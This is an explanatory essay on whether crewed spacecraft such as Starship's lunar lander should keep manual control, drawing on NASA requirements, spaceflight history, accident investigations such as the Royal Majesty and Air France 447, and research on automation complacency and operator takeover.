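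Even in those last few hundred feet, Armstrong was steering through the computer, which turned his hand movements into thruster firings. If it had failed completely, he would have had only a simpler backup system, built to return the crew to orbit, not to land them. When the computer raised unfamiliar alarms during the descent, controllers in Houston took about half a minute to tell him he could continue. A crew at Mars would wait at least 44 minutes for the same answer when the planet is farthest from Earth.

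### A shuttle that people landed and one that landed itself

The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing mode, but no crew used it all the way to the ground. Software flew most of the re-entry. The commander usually took over once the orbiter slowed below the speed of sound, then glided it to the runway with no engine power for a second attempt. In 1982 the crew of STS-3 tested the automatic mode on part of the final approach. The commander took over shortly before touchdown, and the nose rose again as he was lowering it onto the runway.

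Shuttle commanders could land by hand because they practised constantly. Each flew at least 1,000 approaches in a business jet modified to descend as steeply as an orbiter. No Shuttle flight lasted as long as three weeks, but a crew arriving at Mars will have gone months without that kind of practice.

Some of the Shuttle's dependence on people was a design choice. The crew lowered the landing gear with a manual switch, and Rambler's *У NASA и SpaceX возникли разногласия по управлению лунным модулем* repeats an old story, which may or may not be true, that the switch was meant to ensure that the Shuttle could never fly without a person aboard. From 2006, the Shuttle carried a cable that could connect the landing gear and other manual controls to the computers, in case a damaged orbiter had to return without its crew.

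Soviet engineers made the opposite choice for their shuttle, Buran, which flew once, on 15 November 1988, with nobody aboard. According to Rambler, it landed in gusts of up to 20 metres a second, 3 metres to the side of the runway's centre line. The chief designer, Yuri Semenov, recalled that the cosmonauts Igor Volk and Alexei Leonov had wanted to fly it by hand and had complained about him to the Communist Party's Central Committee. After the flight, he defended the design to a newspaper correspondent, saying that manual control on Soviet spacecraft had always been a reserve for when the automation could not cope.

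Buran proved that 1980s software could land a shuttle in bad weather, but one flight is very little evidence of how often the software would have succeeded.

### Docking with a pilot in reserve

Russia's Soyuz follows Semenov's principle. A radar system normally guides the ship to the station while the commander watches, ready to take over with hand controllers. In December 2015 the automatic approach of Soyuz TMA-19M broke off near the International Space Station, and the commander, Yuri Malenchenko, docked by hand.

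In August 2019 Soyuz MS-14, carrying a humanoid robot and no pilot, failed to dock automatically because of a fault in equipment on the station. The ship backed away, cosmonauts moved another Soyuz to free a different port, and MS-14 docked there three days after its first attempt. A pilot aboard might have saved those three days, but the lack of one did no lasting harm because a ship approaching a station can usually retreat and try again. A lander close to the ground may have only seconds to respond to a fault. Manual docking is also risky. In 1997 a cosmonaut crashed a cargo ship into the Mir station while steering it by remote control.

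SpaceX's Crew Dragon is more automated than Soyuz. ArcaMax, a news site, reports that the capsule has made all its station dockings automatically. According to Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026), SpaceX wanted only touchscreens in the cockpit, while NASA wanted astronauts to be able to pilot the capsule more directly. They compromised by letting astronauts fly it manually through the touchscreens.

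Boeing's Starliner has conventional hand controls, which Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams needed in June 2024 when several thrusters shut down during their approach to the station. ArcaMax credits the manual controls with helping the astronauts, but VPK.name reports, citing NASA's auditors, that the crew had no effective means of control. Wilmore's account in a 2025 interview with Ars Technica reconciles the two. He was flying by hand, but his controls could do less with each thruster he lost, until controllers in Houston restarted most of the failed thrusters. NASA later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although control was regained before docking.

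Starliner therefore gives only limited support to the case for manual control. Wilmore could compensate for a guidance fault by steering manually, but he needed working thrusters, and people on Earth restored the ones that had failed. That September, the capsule returned without a crew and landed safely (Australian Aviation, *Boeing Starliner debacle was top-level mishap, says NASA report*, 2026).

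### What NASA requires, and what counts as manual

Before a spacecraft's first crewed mission, NASA must certify it as safe for people, a process called human-rating. The current procedure is in NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017). The detailed technical requirements are in a separate standard, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*, which NASA approved in December 2023.

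NASA requires that the crew be able to manually control the spacecraft's path and attitude (the direction it points). The only exception is the climb through the atmosphere, when departing from the planned path could break the vehicle or overheat it. NASA also requires that the crew be able to override higher-level software, including automatic aborts and mode changes, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

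Every command on a modern spacecraft passes through software, so "manual" needs a definition. Software usually handles navigation, which works out where the vehicle is; guidance, which chooses a path to the target; and flight control, which fires the engines and thrusters to follow that path. In a draft of the 2023 standard, NASA explains which kinds of crew control satisfy the requirement.

| What the crew can do | Faults the crew can get around | Does it count as manual control? |
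|---|---|---|
| Choose among options that the automatic guidance presents | None that affect all the options | No |
| Steer through the main flight control system, bypassing guidance | A bad target or a bad path | Yes, as the minimum |
| Steer through an independent flight control system | Failures in the main guidance, navigation or flight control | Yes, as the most robust form |

By this definition, moving the landing target on Apollo would probably not have been enough, because the computer still calculated the path. Armstrong's control in the final descent would roughly have met the minimum. The test is which software the command bypasses, so a touchscreen could qualify even where a joystick did not. A pilot who taps one of three landing sites on a screen cannot override the guidance if it has miscalculated where the ground is.

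Manual control also has to work well enough to be worth using. NASA (2026) approved the latest revision of its *Spaceflight Human-System Standard* in July. For manual piloting, it requires the delay between moving a control and seeing the result to be under 100 milliseconds for urgent tasks such as a lunar landing, and under 200 for gentler ones such as docking. With longer delays, pilots tend to overcorrect and can set the vehicle swinging. The standard also requires a way for the crew to start automatic emergency responses by hand, such as a fixed button, in case they notice a danger the sensors have missed.

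The human-rating standard also sets a minimum for how the vehicle handles, using the Cooper-Harper scale, on which a test pilot rates an aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A spacecraft that is working normally must score between 1 and 3, which means the pilot can do the task well without unusual effort. Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's Orion capsule, in April 2026, included a test of manual handling. The plan was for the astronauts to fly Orion by hand around the spent upper stage of their rocket, as if approaching another spacecraft, before leaving for the Moon. This kind of test cannot measure how the same pilot would take over a failing vehicle after six months in space, because it is done in a working vehicle by a pilot fresh from training, with controllers on the radio.

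Some of the requirements favour automation. If a rocket is about to fail during launch, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically, because the failure would take effect before a person could react. The spacecraft must also be able to keep the crew alive without help from Earth. NASA still wants a human override because it is hard to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, and the spacecraft needs a way to limit the harm if it does.

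The requirements also apply to systems that aren't used to fly the spacecraft. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control any system if doing so is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. That would include a cooling pump or a carbon dioxide scrubber on the way to Mars, but the draft lets each programme decide how much control the crew get over individual functions.

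### The dispute over the Starship lander

NASA has contracts with SpaceX and Blue Origin for landers to take astronauts to the Moon's surface. The agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits its programmes, reported on 10 March 2026 that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the company's planned way of landing Starship meets the intent of the manual control requirement (*NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, IG-26-004).

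*NASA audit exposes gaps in Artemis lunar lander safety testing* (2026) reports that the auditors noted SpaceX's stated commitment to meeting the requirement, but found that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed a "worsening trend". VPK.name points out that the audit does not describe the disagreement in detail, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of control SpaceX is offering. The word "intent" suggests a disagreement about what counts as manual control, but that is a guess.

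The dispute will become more serious if the two sides have no concrete solution by the critical design review, when NASA examines a detailed design. The auditors warned that the design may then "lock in automation as the only available landing method", as quoted in the press account *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The alternative would be late changes that delay the programme. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement so that it could stay on schedule.

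NASA has waived the manual control requirement before, for Crew Dragon. Dragon does have manual controls, but the requirement covers nearly every phase of flight. The auditors object to repeating the waiver for Starship because SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before Dragon carried people, while Starship will have no comparable history when it first lands a crew on the Moon.

Dragon's cargo flights provided good evidence about its navigation, thrusters and re-entry, but little about automatic docking. The original cargo Dragon stopped near the International Space Station, and astronauts inside the station caught it with a robotic arm. The version that docks itself had done so only once, without a crew, before astronauts first relied on it in May 2020.

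The evidence is better now, but flight history alone is weaker evidence than a list of successes makes it look. NASA OIG counts 12 crewed missions since Dragon's certification in 2020. If every docking has the same unknown chance *f* of failing, the chance of 12 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^12, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 22%. So 12 successes alone cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as one in five. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 successes. Engineers also have evidence from simulations, component tests and the dockings of newer cargo Dragons, and nobody thinks Dragon fails one time in five.

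By the same formula, a single uncrewed Starship landing would prove little, since one success is compatible with almost any failure rate. The planned demonstration also will not closely match the crewed mission. It need not carry life support, airlocks or the elevator that takes astronauts down to the surface, so the vehicle will have a different weight, which affects how it brakes and balances. Starship has little room for error in balance. At 171 feet, it is more than seven times the height of Apollo's lander, and the auditors were concerned that it could tip over on the rough ground near the lunar South Pole. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* adds that NASA would have no way to rescue a crew stranded there.

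Blue Origin had not yet made the key decisions about manual control of its lander, Blue Moon, when the auditors reported. It could still design the controls into the lander, which is cheaper than adding them to a finished vehicle.

NASA accepted both of the audit's recommendations on crew safety. It will review the Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers and update its analyses of how crews could survive an emergency. Neither step commits NASA to refusing a waiver for Starship. In May, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* described the disagreement as ongoing. NASA plans the first landing, Artemis IV, for 2028. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, reports that as late as November it was still open whether that mission would use Starship.

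### When does a pilot make the vehicle safer?

Supporters of automatic landing can cite Buran, Dragon's dockings and robotic Moon landers. China's Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6, India's Chandrayaan-3 and Firefly's Blue Ghost all landed upright between 2020 and 2025, but at least six other landers crashed or fell over in the same years. VPK.name's objection that nearly every robotic landing attempt of the 2020s ended in a crash or a toppled lander is therefore too harsh, though the record is still a poor one for anyone proposing to put people aboard without a backup. Most of the failures came from small programmes with far less money for testing than a crewed lander has, so the risk for Starship is probably lower than this record suggests.

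The argument for a pilot rests on failures that designers did not foresee. Software can respond only to what its sensors detect and its programming covers, and Armstrong's boulders were outside both. But manual control also gives the crew a way to wreck a landing that would have gone well. Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails in a way a pilot could correct, *s* the chance that the pilot does correct it, and *e* the chance that a pilot with manual control ruins a landing that the automation would have completed. Manual control makes the landing safer only if

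*p* × *s* > *e*

If the automation fails in a correctable way once in 100 landings and the pilot saves half of those, manual control helps as long as the pilot causes fewer than one disaster in 200 landings. Making the automation ten times better lowers that limit to one in 2,000. Better automation therefore weakens the case for a pilot even if the pilot is as good as before, and a pilot who seldom flies may well be worse. SpaceX's position makes sense if *p* will be very small, while NASA's makes sense if nobody can yet show that it is. Nobody has measured any of the three numbers for Starship, though simulated lunar landings give some idea of how well people take over.

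The SpaceShipTwo accident shows how *e* can become large. SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built and tested for Virgin Galactic's tourist flights. The pilots could swing its tail upwards, into a position called the feather, to slow its descent from space. Locks held the tail down during the climb, and the copilot was supposed to release them once the plane had passed 1.4 times the speed of sound. By then the air pressed the tail down, and the pilots still had time to cut the climb short if the locks had jammed. Near the speed of sound, however, the air pushed the tail up with more force than the feather's motors could resist, so only the locks held it in place.

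On 31 October 2014 the copilot, Michael Alsbury, released the tail locks at about 0.8 times the speed of sound. Nobody had commanded the tail to move, but the air forced it up and the plane broke apart within seconds. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, survived with serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the design, because Scaled Composites had not considered that a pilot might release the locks too early and had not protected the vehicle against that single mistake. Alsbury was working from memory, under time pressure, in vibration and acceleration that he had not recently experienced.

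Alsbury did a routine task a few seconds too soon. The accident is strong evidence that designers must count the ways a crew can cause harm as well as the ways it can help. Because he was not overruling automation or dealing with a surprise, it is not evidence of whether pilots can rescue a failing vehicle. Virgin Galactic left the job with the pilots but later added an inhibit, a device that stops them from releasing the locks during the dangerous part of the flight.

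NASA's standard already requires this kind of protection. A spacecraft must survive at least one "inadvertent operator action" without a catastrophe, even after another part has failed. Alsbury's action might not count as inadvertent, because he meant to move the handle and only got the timing wrong. A designer who reads the word narrowly would protect against a switch bumped by accident but not against a deliberate action at the wrong time, which is the mistake that destroyed SpaceShipTwo.

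An inhibit also takes authority away from the crew, which appears to conflict with their right to override the software. NASA's condition on overrides resolves most of this conflict, because it doesn't require an override that would itself cause a catastrophe. The hard case is an inhibit that wrongly blocks the crew. If a faulty sensor had reported too low a speed on SpaceShipTwo, an inhibit that relied on it could have kept the tail locked when the pilots needed it for re-entry. Designers can allow for this by adding a guarded bypass that requires two separate, deliberate actions. Moving one handle too early would then not unlock the tail, but a crew with good reason to distrust the sensor could still release the locks.

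## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

When a sensor has been right every day for months, people tend to stop comparing its readings with anything else. Researchers call this *complacency*, which means checking automation less often than its chance of failure warrants. Unless somebody makes that comparison, the crew can't have good reason to distrust the sensor.

In the experiments, complacent operators are usually busy with other tasks, so the word need not imply laziness as it does in everyday use. Complacency is a way of behaving, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers can measure by asking people how far they would rely on a machine. An astronaut may say that she distrusts a leak detector and still never look at the pressure gauge, because she is repairing a treadmill. Her crewmate may trust the detector completely and still read the gauge every hour,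 because it is on his checklist.

### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, taking the ship's position from a GPS receiver and correcting for wind and current. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

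About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only compass heading and speed, so it doesn't account for drift. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to respond to this. The receiver could have set off a separate, louder alarm, but nobody had connected one.

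For about 34 hours the wind and sea pushed the ship slowly westward. The officers plotted its position on a chart every hour, as the master had ordered, but they took each position from the same GPS receiver that was giving the autopilot wrong positions, so the chart always agreed with the autopilot. The officers must have read the receiver's small screen more than thirty times. They all knew what the letters on it meant but testified that they had not seen them.

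The ship also carried Loran-C, an older navigation system that uses radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB still concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them, because regular comparisons should have exposed the error.

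The officers relied on an alarm to warn them of bad position data. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. On this voyage, once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were nearly identical, so the alarm could not detect that both were wrong.

That evening the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He could not see it in the glare of the sunset, and he thought he didn't need to, because his displays showed the ship on course. The second officer took over at 20:00 and never found the next buoy, but told the master he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts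 reported high red lights to him, and then blue and white water straight ahead, but he did not act on either report. At 22:25 the ship ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first among the probable causes, along with inadequate training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. An oversight with the depth alarm also contributed. The crew usually set it to 3 metres, but on this voyage it was set to zero. The NTSB thought the correct setting might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

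This voyage is good evidence that people can check automation every hour and learn nothing when the check uses the same source as the automation. Investigators studied the voyage because it ended badly, so it is not evidence of how often crews stop checking.

### An experiment with three tasks at once

Unlike an accident, a laboratory experiment can show how people with different experience of a machine see the same failure. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people, who flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions.

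In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once: keeping a drifting marker on target by hand, managing the aircraft's fuel, and supervising a system that automation was already monitoring. The automation dealt with most malfunctions, but the person had to notice the ones it missed.

The experimenters varied the automation's reliability, which was the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some people it stayed constant, at either a high level (about 88%) or a low one (about 56%), and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions the automation missed, while those with varying reliability caught roughly four-fifths.

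Some people in the constant groups had automation that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. This suggests that people check automation less when its performance is steady, even if it doesn't perform very well.

In the other experiment, supervising the automation was the only task. People then caught its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied, so the failures were easy enough to see if people looked. The people with three tasks missed them because they were looking at something else, which makes laziness an unlikely explanation.

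These were half-hour sessions with frequent malfunctions, so the figures are weak evidence about a crew that meets one serious fault after eight months. The participants were not astronauts either, but later studies give no reason to think that expertise solves the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to act on a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no alert. It affects teams as well as individuals, and neither instructions nor training prevents it. A Mars crew therefore cannot rely on careful selection, a strict briefing or having a second person check. The master of the Royal Majesty was a second person checking,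 but he looked at the same chart and display as his officers.

### How reliable machines lose people's attention

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot watch them all, so they check each one now and then. If they neglect a manual task, they see the result almost at once, such as a marker drifting off target, but neglecting a reliable automatic system usually has no visible result. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one feels safer. People with a light workload still have attention to spare for the raw readings. As the workload rises, they take attention away from the task that seems to need it least.

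This account fits both results from 1993. Automation with varying reliability gave people a reason to keep checking, because they had seen it perform poorly at times. People whose only task was to supervise the automation had nothing else competing for their attention.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of a human operator based on a similar process. The simulation reproduces the basic effect and the effects of varying reliability and more complex tasks. Its developers built it to explain findings they already knew, so it shows that the explanation can work but is weaker evidence that it is correct.

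People can also look in the right place and miss what is there. The officers of the Royal Majesty read coordinates from a screen that also displayed "DR", but they didn't notice the letters. Someone counting how often they looked at the receiver would have judged them diligent.

Giving one astronaut nothing to do except watch the automation would probably fail, despite the single-task result, because attention declines over time. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that this happens in any continuous watching task, however expert or motivated the person is, and that designers should stop trying to overcome it with training or willpower. The paper is a commentary, not a new experiment on automation, but it draws on extensive research. People in the single-task experiment watched for half an hour at a time and had plenty to find, while an astronaut watching a healthy cooling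 loop for a six-hour shift would have almost nothing to find.

### When is it right not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a basic objection to this research in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They pointed out that checking a reliable system only rarely can be sensible. Anyone who does this will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

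A small calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that the automation fails λ times an hour on average, that each check costs *c*, and that each hour of unnoticed failure costs *h*. A failure will begin, on average, halfway between two checks. A person who checks every *T* hours therefore pays

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of failures that nobody has noticed yet. The total is lowest when

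*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*)

Suppose the automation fails once in 100 hours, a check takes one minute, and an hour of unnoticed failure is as bad as losing an hour of work. The best interval between checks is then about 1.8 hours. If an experimenter counted failures as missed when they weren't found within ten minutes, a person checking at that interval would miss about nine in ten.

Making the automation 100 times more reliable lengthens the best interval between checks tenfold, to about 18 hours. Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that people should check better machines less often. But the harm from an unnoticed failure matters as much as the reliability. If each hour that a failure goes unnoticed does 10,000 times as much harm, as it easily could when the failure threatens the crew, the best interval for the more reliable machine falls from 18 hours to 11 minutes.

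The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a fault does no damage for an hour and then kills someone, checks have to be less than an hour apart to catch it reliably. A crew that checks every two hours will be too late about half the time.

By this standard, the officers of the Royal Majesty are hard to defend. Glancing at the Loran-C would have taken them a few seconds an hour, and the danger of being off course grew as they approached a coast full of shoals. The people in the 1993 experiment are easier to defend, because they had two other tasks to do and nobody knows how much each missed malfunction should have mattered to them.

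*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to work out how often people should check the automation in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. In this model, people should check equally often however reliable the automation is. The square-root formula gives a different answer, so the best rate evidently depends on how the modeller describes the task and its penalties.

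The model gives mixed evidence of complacency when applied to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others, as one would expect if they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

There may also be no single cause. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that many errors that look like complacency may come from the way people make decisions under uncertainty. How someone uses a computer's help varies with the details of the case, the person's skill and the design of the machine, so two operators can miss the same fault for different reasons.

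To settle this dispute, an experimenter has to record when people look at the raw data, not just count the failures they miss. The experimenter can then compare how often people check with the best rate, calculated in advance from how often the automation fails, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss would do. People who check less often than that are complacent, even on a day when nothing fails.

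### A simulated life-support system

Recording every check is hard in a real control room, where people can glance at a dial without leaving a trace. It is much easier in the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support. The psychologist Robert Hockey and his colleagues developed it to study how stress affects complex work. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits, and occasionally a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor fails.

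A later version, AutoCAMS, adds an automated assistant that sounds an alarm when it detects a fault, gives a diagnosis and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator carries out the steps and orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is right. Operators can also look up the tank levels, gas flows and recent history for themselves. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log shows what each person checked and when. Operators must write down one reading every minute and respond quickly to a symbol that appears at random, so that checking competes with other work.

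Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used AutoCAMS to test whether people check automation more after seeing it fail (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). They trained 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following the instructions. They told all the students that the assistant could fail and warned them to cross-check it. During training, the assistant missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students and caught all ten for the rest.

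The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The assistant handled the first nine correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that it could fail, 80% did not notice the tenth fault before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in training. These percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. The groups are very small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The logs also show that, in the quiet periods before faults, the students who had seen failures looked up about 19 readings a minute, and the others about 14.

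A warning alone evidently had little effect, but students learned a lot from one real failure. When the assistant missed another fault later in the test, the two groups were almost equally good at noticing it (22% and 18% missed it), because the students without failures in training had learned from getting the earlier one wrong. That mistake did little harm in a simulation, but on a spacecraft the first missed alarm could have serious consequences.

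### What seeing failures did not fix

The students who had seen missed alarms became more careful only about missed alarms. When the assistant offered a diagnosis, both groups looked up only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it. The diagnosis for the last fault was wrong, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. Those who caught the error had looked up 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who missed it. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at every reading they needed to reject it, much as the ship's officers had read a screen without taking in two of its letters.

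Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which the assistant instead gave false diagnoses during training. The students later verified its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings any more often while it was silent. Both experiments suggest that people learn which part of a machine to distrust and keep relying on the rest.

The Royal Majesty's officers may also have learned to recognise only obvious GPS failures. They knew that the signal sometimes broke up, which they called chopping. When it did, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. The NTSB thought the officers probably took the absence of these signs to mean that all was well.

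It is debatable whether a score of 60% counts as complacency. Bahner and colleagues compared the students' checking with the checks needed to verify a diagnosis completely, not with how much verification was worth the effort. After nine correct diagnoses in a row, a partial check is not obviously foolish, especially when there are other tasks to do. AutoCAMS records the checks, which is the hard part of the measurement. Experimenters could complete it by setting a penalty for each click and each missed fault and telling people the penalties beforehand.

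The results also complicate the conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. Failing to act because the machine gave no alert is one form of that bias, and training cut the number of students who overlooked a silent failure by more than three-quarters. Training seems to work when people experience the particular failure they need to catch. Trainers therefore have to let astronauts act on a bad diagnosis if they want them to verify diagnoses, and let some alarms fail if they want them to watch for missed alarms.

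That takes a lot of time when a ship has dozens of automated functions and the crew has perhaps two years to prepare. The students also took the test straight after training, so their results don't show whether the effect would last for months. Trainers could renew the effect during the flight by running simulated faults on a copy of the ship's software. They should keep those exercises clearly separate from the real displays, or the crew may mistake a real fault for a drill.

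Designers can also hand a function back to the crew from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and its simulated operator also benefits. On the way to Mars, an astronaut might take over monitoring the carbon dioxide scrubber for an hour every week. This only helps if she has a carbon dioxide sensor that the scrubber's software does not use. With a shared sensor, she could log its readings for two years and, like the officers plotting their chart, never find out that they were wrong.

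## What happens when automation fails and a person must take over?

When a crew discovers that an automatic system has failed, someone has to do its job. Researchers call this moment a *takeover*. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why takeovers tend to go badly. She was a psychologist who studied chemical plants and similar industries, but most of her argument also applies to spacecraft.

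Designers often automate because they think human operators are unreliable, but they still leave those operators the remaining tasks, including dealing with breakdowns. A plant breakdown requires unusual actions, so whoever takes over should be more skilled and less busy than average. Instead, that person is suddenly very busy and has had little practice, because the automation did the ordinary work.

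The person taking over also lacks context. Bainbridge pointed out that people who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of it, made up more of conclusions and predictions than of raw readings. Building that picture takes time, so operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An astronaut woken by an alarm at night doesn't have that time.

Automation can also hide a fault until it is severe. Suppose a cooling loop slowly loses fluid and its controller compensates by opening a valve a little further each day. The temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open, then climbs, and the crew has to take over when the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor the variables they control for unusual trends, which in this case would include the valve's slow opening.

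### Losing track of the system

Psychologists call an operator's understanding of what is happening *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided it into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. For example, an astronaut may notice that a valve in a cooling loop is 90% open, understand that it is making up for a leak, and predict that the loop will overheat tomorrow. If she only notices the valve's position, she may miss the problem even though she has read the display correctly.

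In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether automation weakens this awareness. People chose routes in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend decisions. The experiment compared five arrangements, from least to most automated: the person chose unaided, the program gave advice, the program acted with the person's consent, the program acted unless the person vetoed it, or the program made every choice. Then the program failed, and everyone had to choose routes without it.

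People who had left every choice to the program took longer to decide than those who had worked unaided. They could still report the basic facts, but they understood them less well. The losses were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route can skip working out what the facts imply, which they would have to do if they chose it themselves.

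Unlike complacency, this problem can affect someone who checks every reading, so more checking will not necessarily fix it. But the experiment's main result was slower decisions, and a delay matters only if the fault does harm in the meantime.

### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from its recorders.

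The captain left the cockpit at about 02:02, with two copilots in charge. At 02:10:05 the aircraft's speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

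One copilot took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and as he corrected the roll he also pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. The aircraft climbed steeply. The other copilot told him several times to go down, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

At 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot flying the aircraft selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, then began to fall.

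The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds of his return, the stall warning stopped because the software rejects its measurements of the wing's angle when the measured speed is very low, but the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. The crew never diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died.

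The original fault was small. The aircraft had been in steady, level flight, and the probes cleared within about a minute. The procedure for unreliable speed readings was to hold a set pitch and thrust, but BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with that procedure. The copilots had not practised it at high altitude.

The captain's return is relevant to how a Mars crew should plan its nights. He was the most experienced pilot aboard, but he walked into an emergency he had not seen develop, and the warning that could have explained it had just stopped. A spacecraft's commander who is woken to help with a problem also needs time to catch up. Bainbridge added that a supervisor who is called in cannot take over either without having kept up the necessary knowledge and skills.

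One crash cannot show how often takeovers fail. BEA also studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and those crews kept control. The crash also cannot show whether the crew would have coped better with a less capable autopilot. Testing that requires experiments that vary how much the automation does.

### Does more automation make takeover worse?

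Some researchers expect more automation to make failures worse, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It covered 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

The studies measured different things, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each study, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating two outcomes as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. It then calculated the rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

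| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

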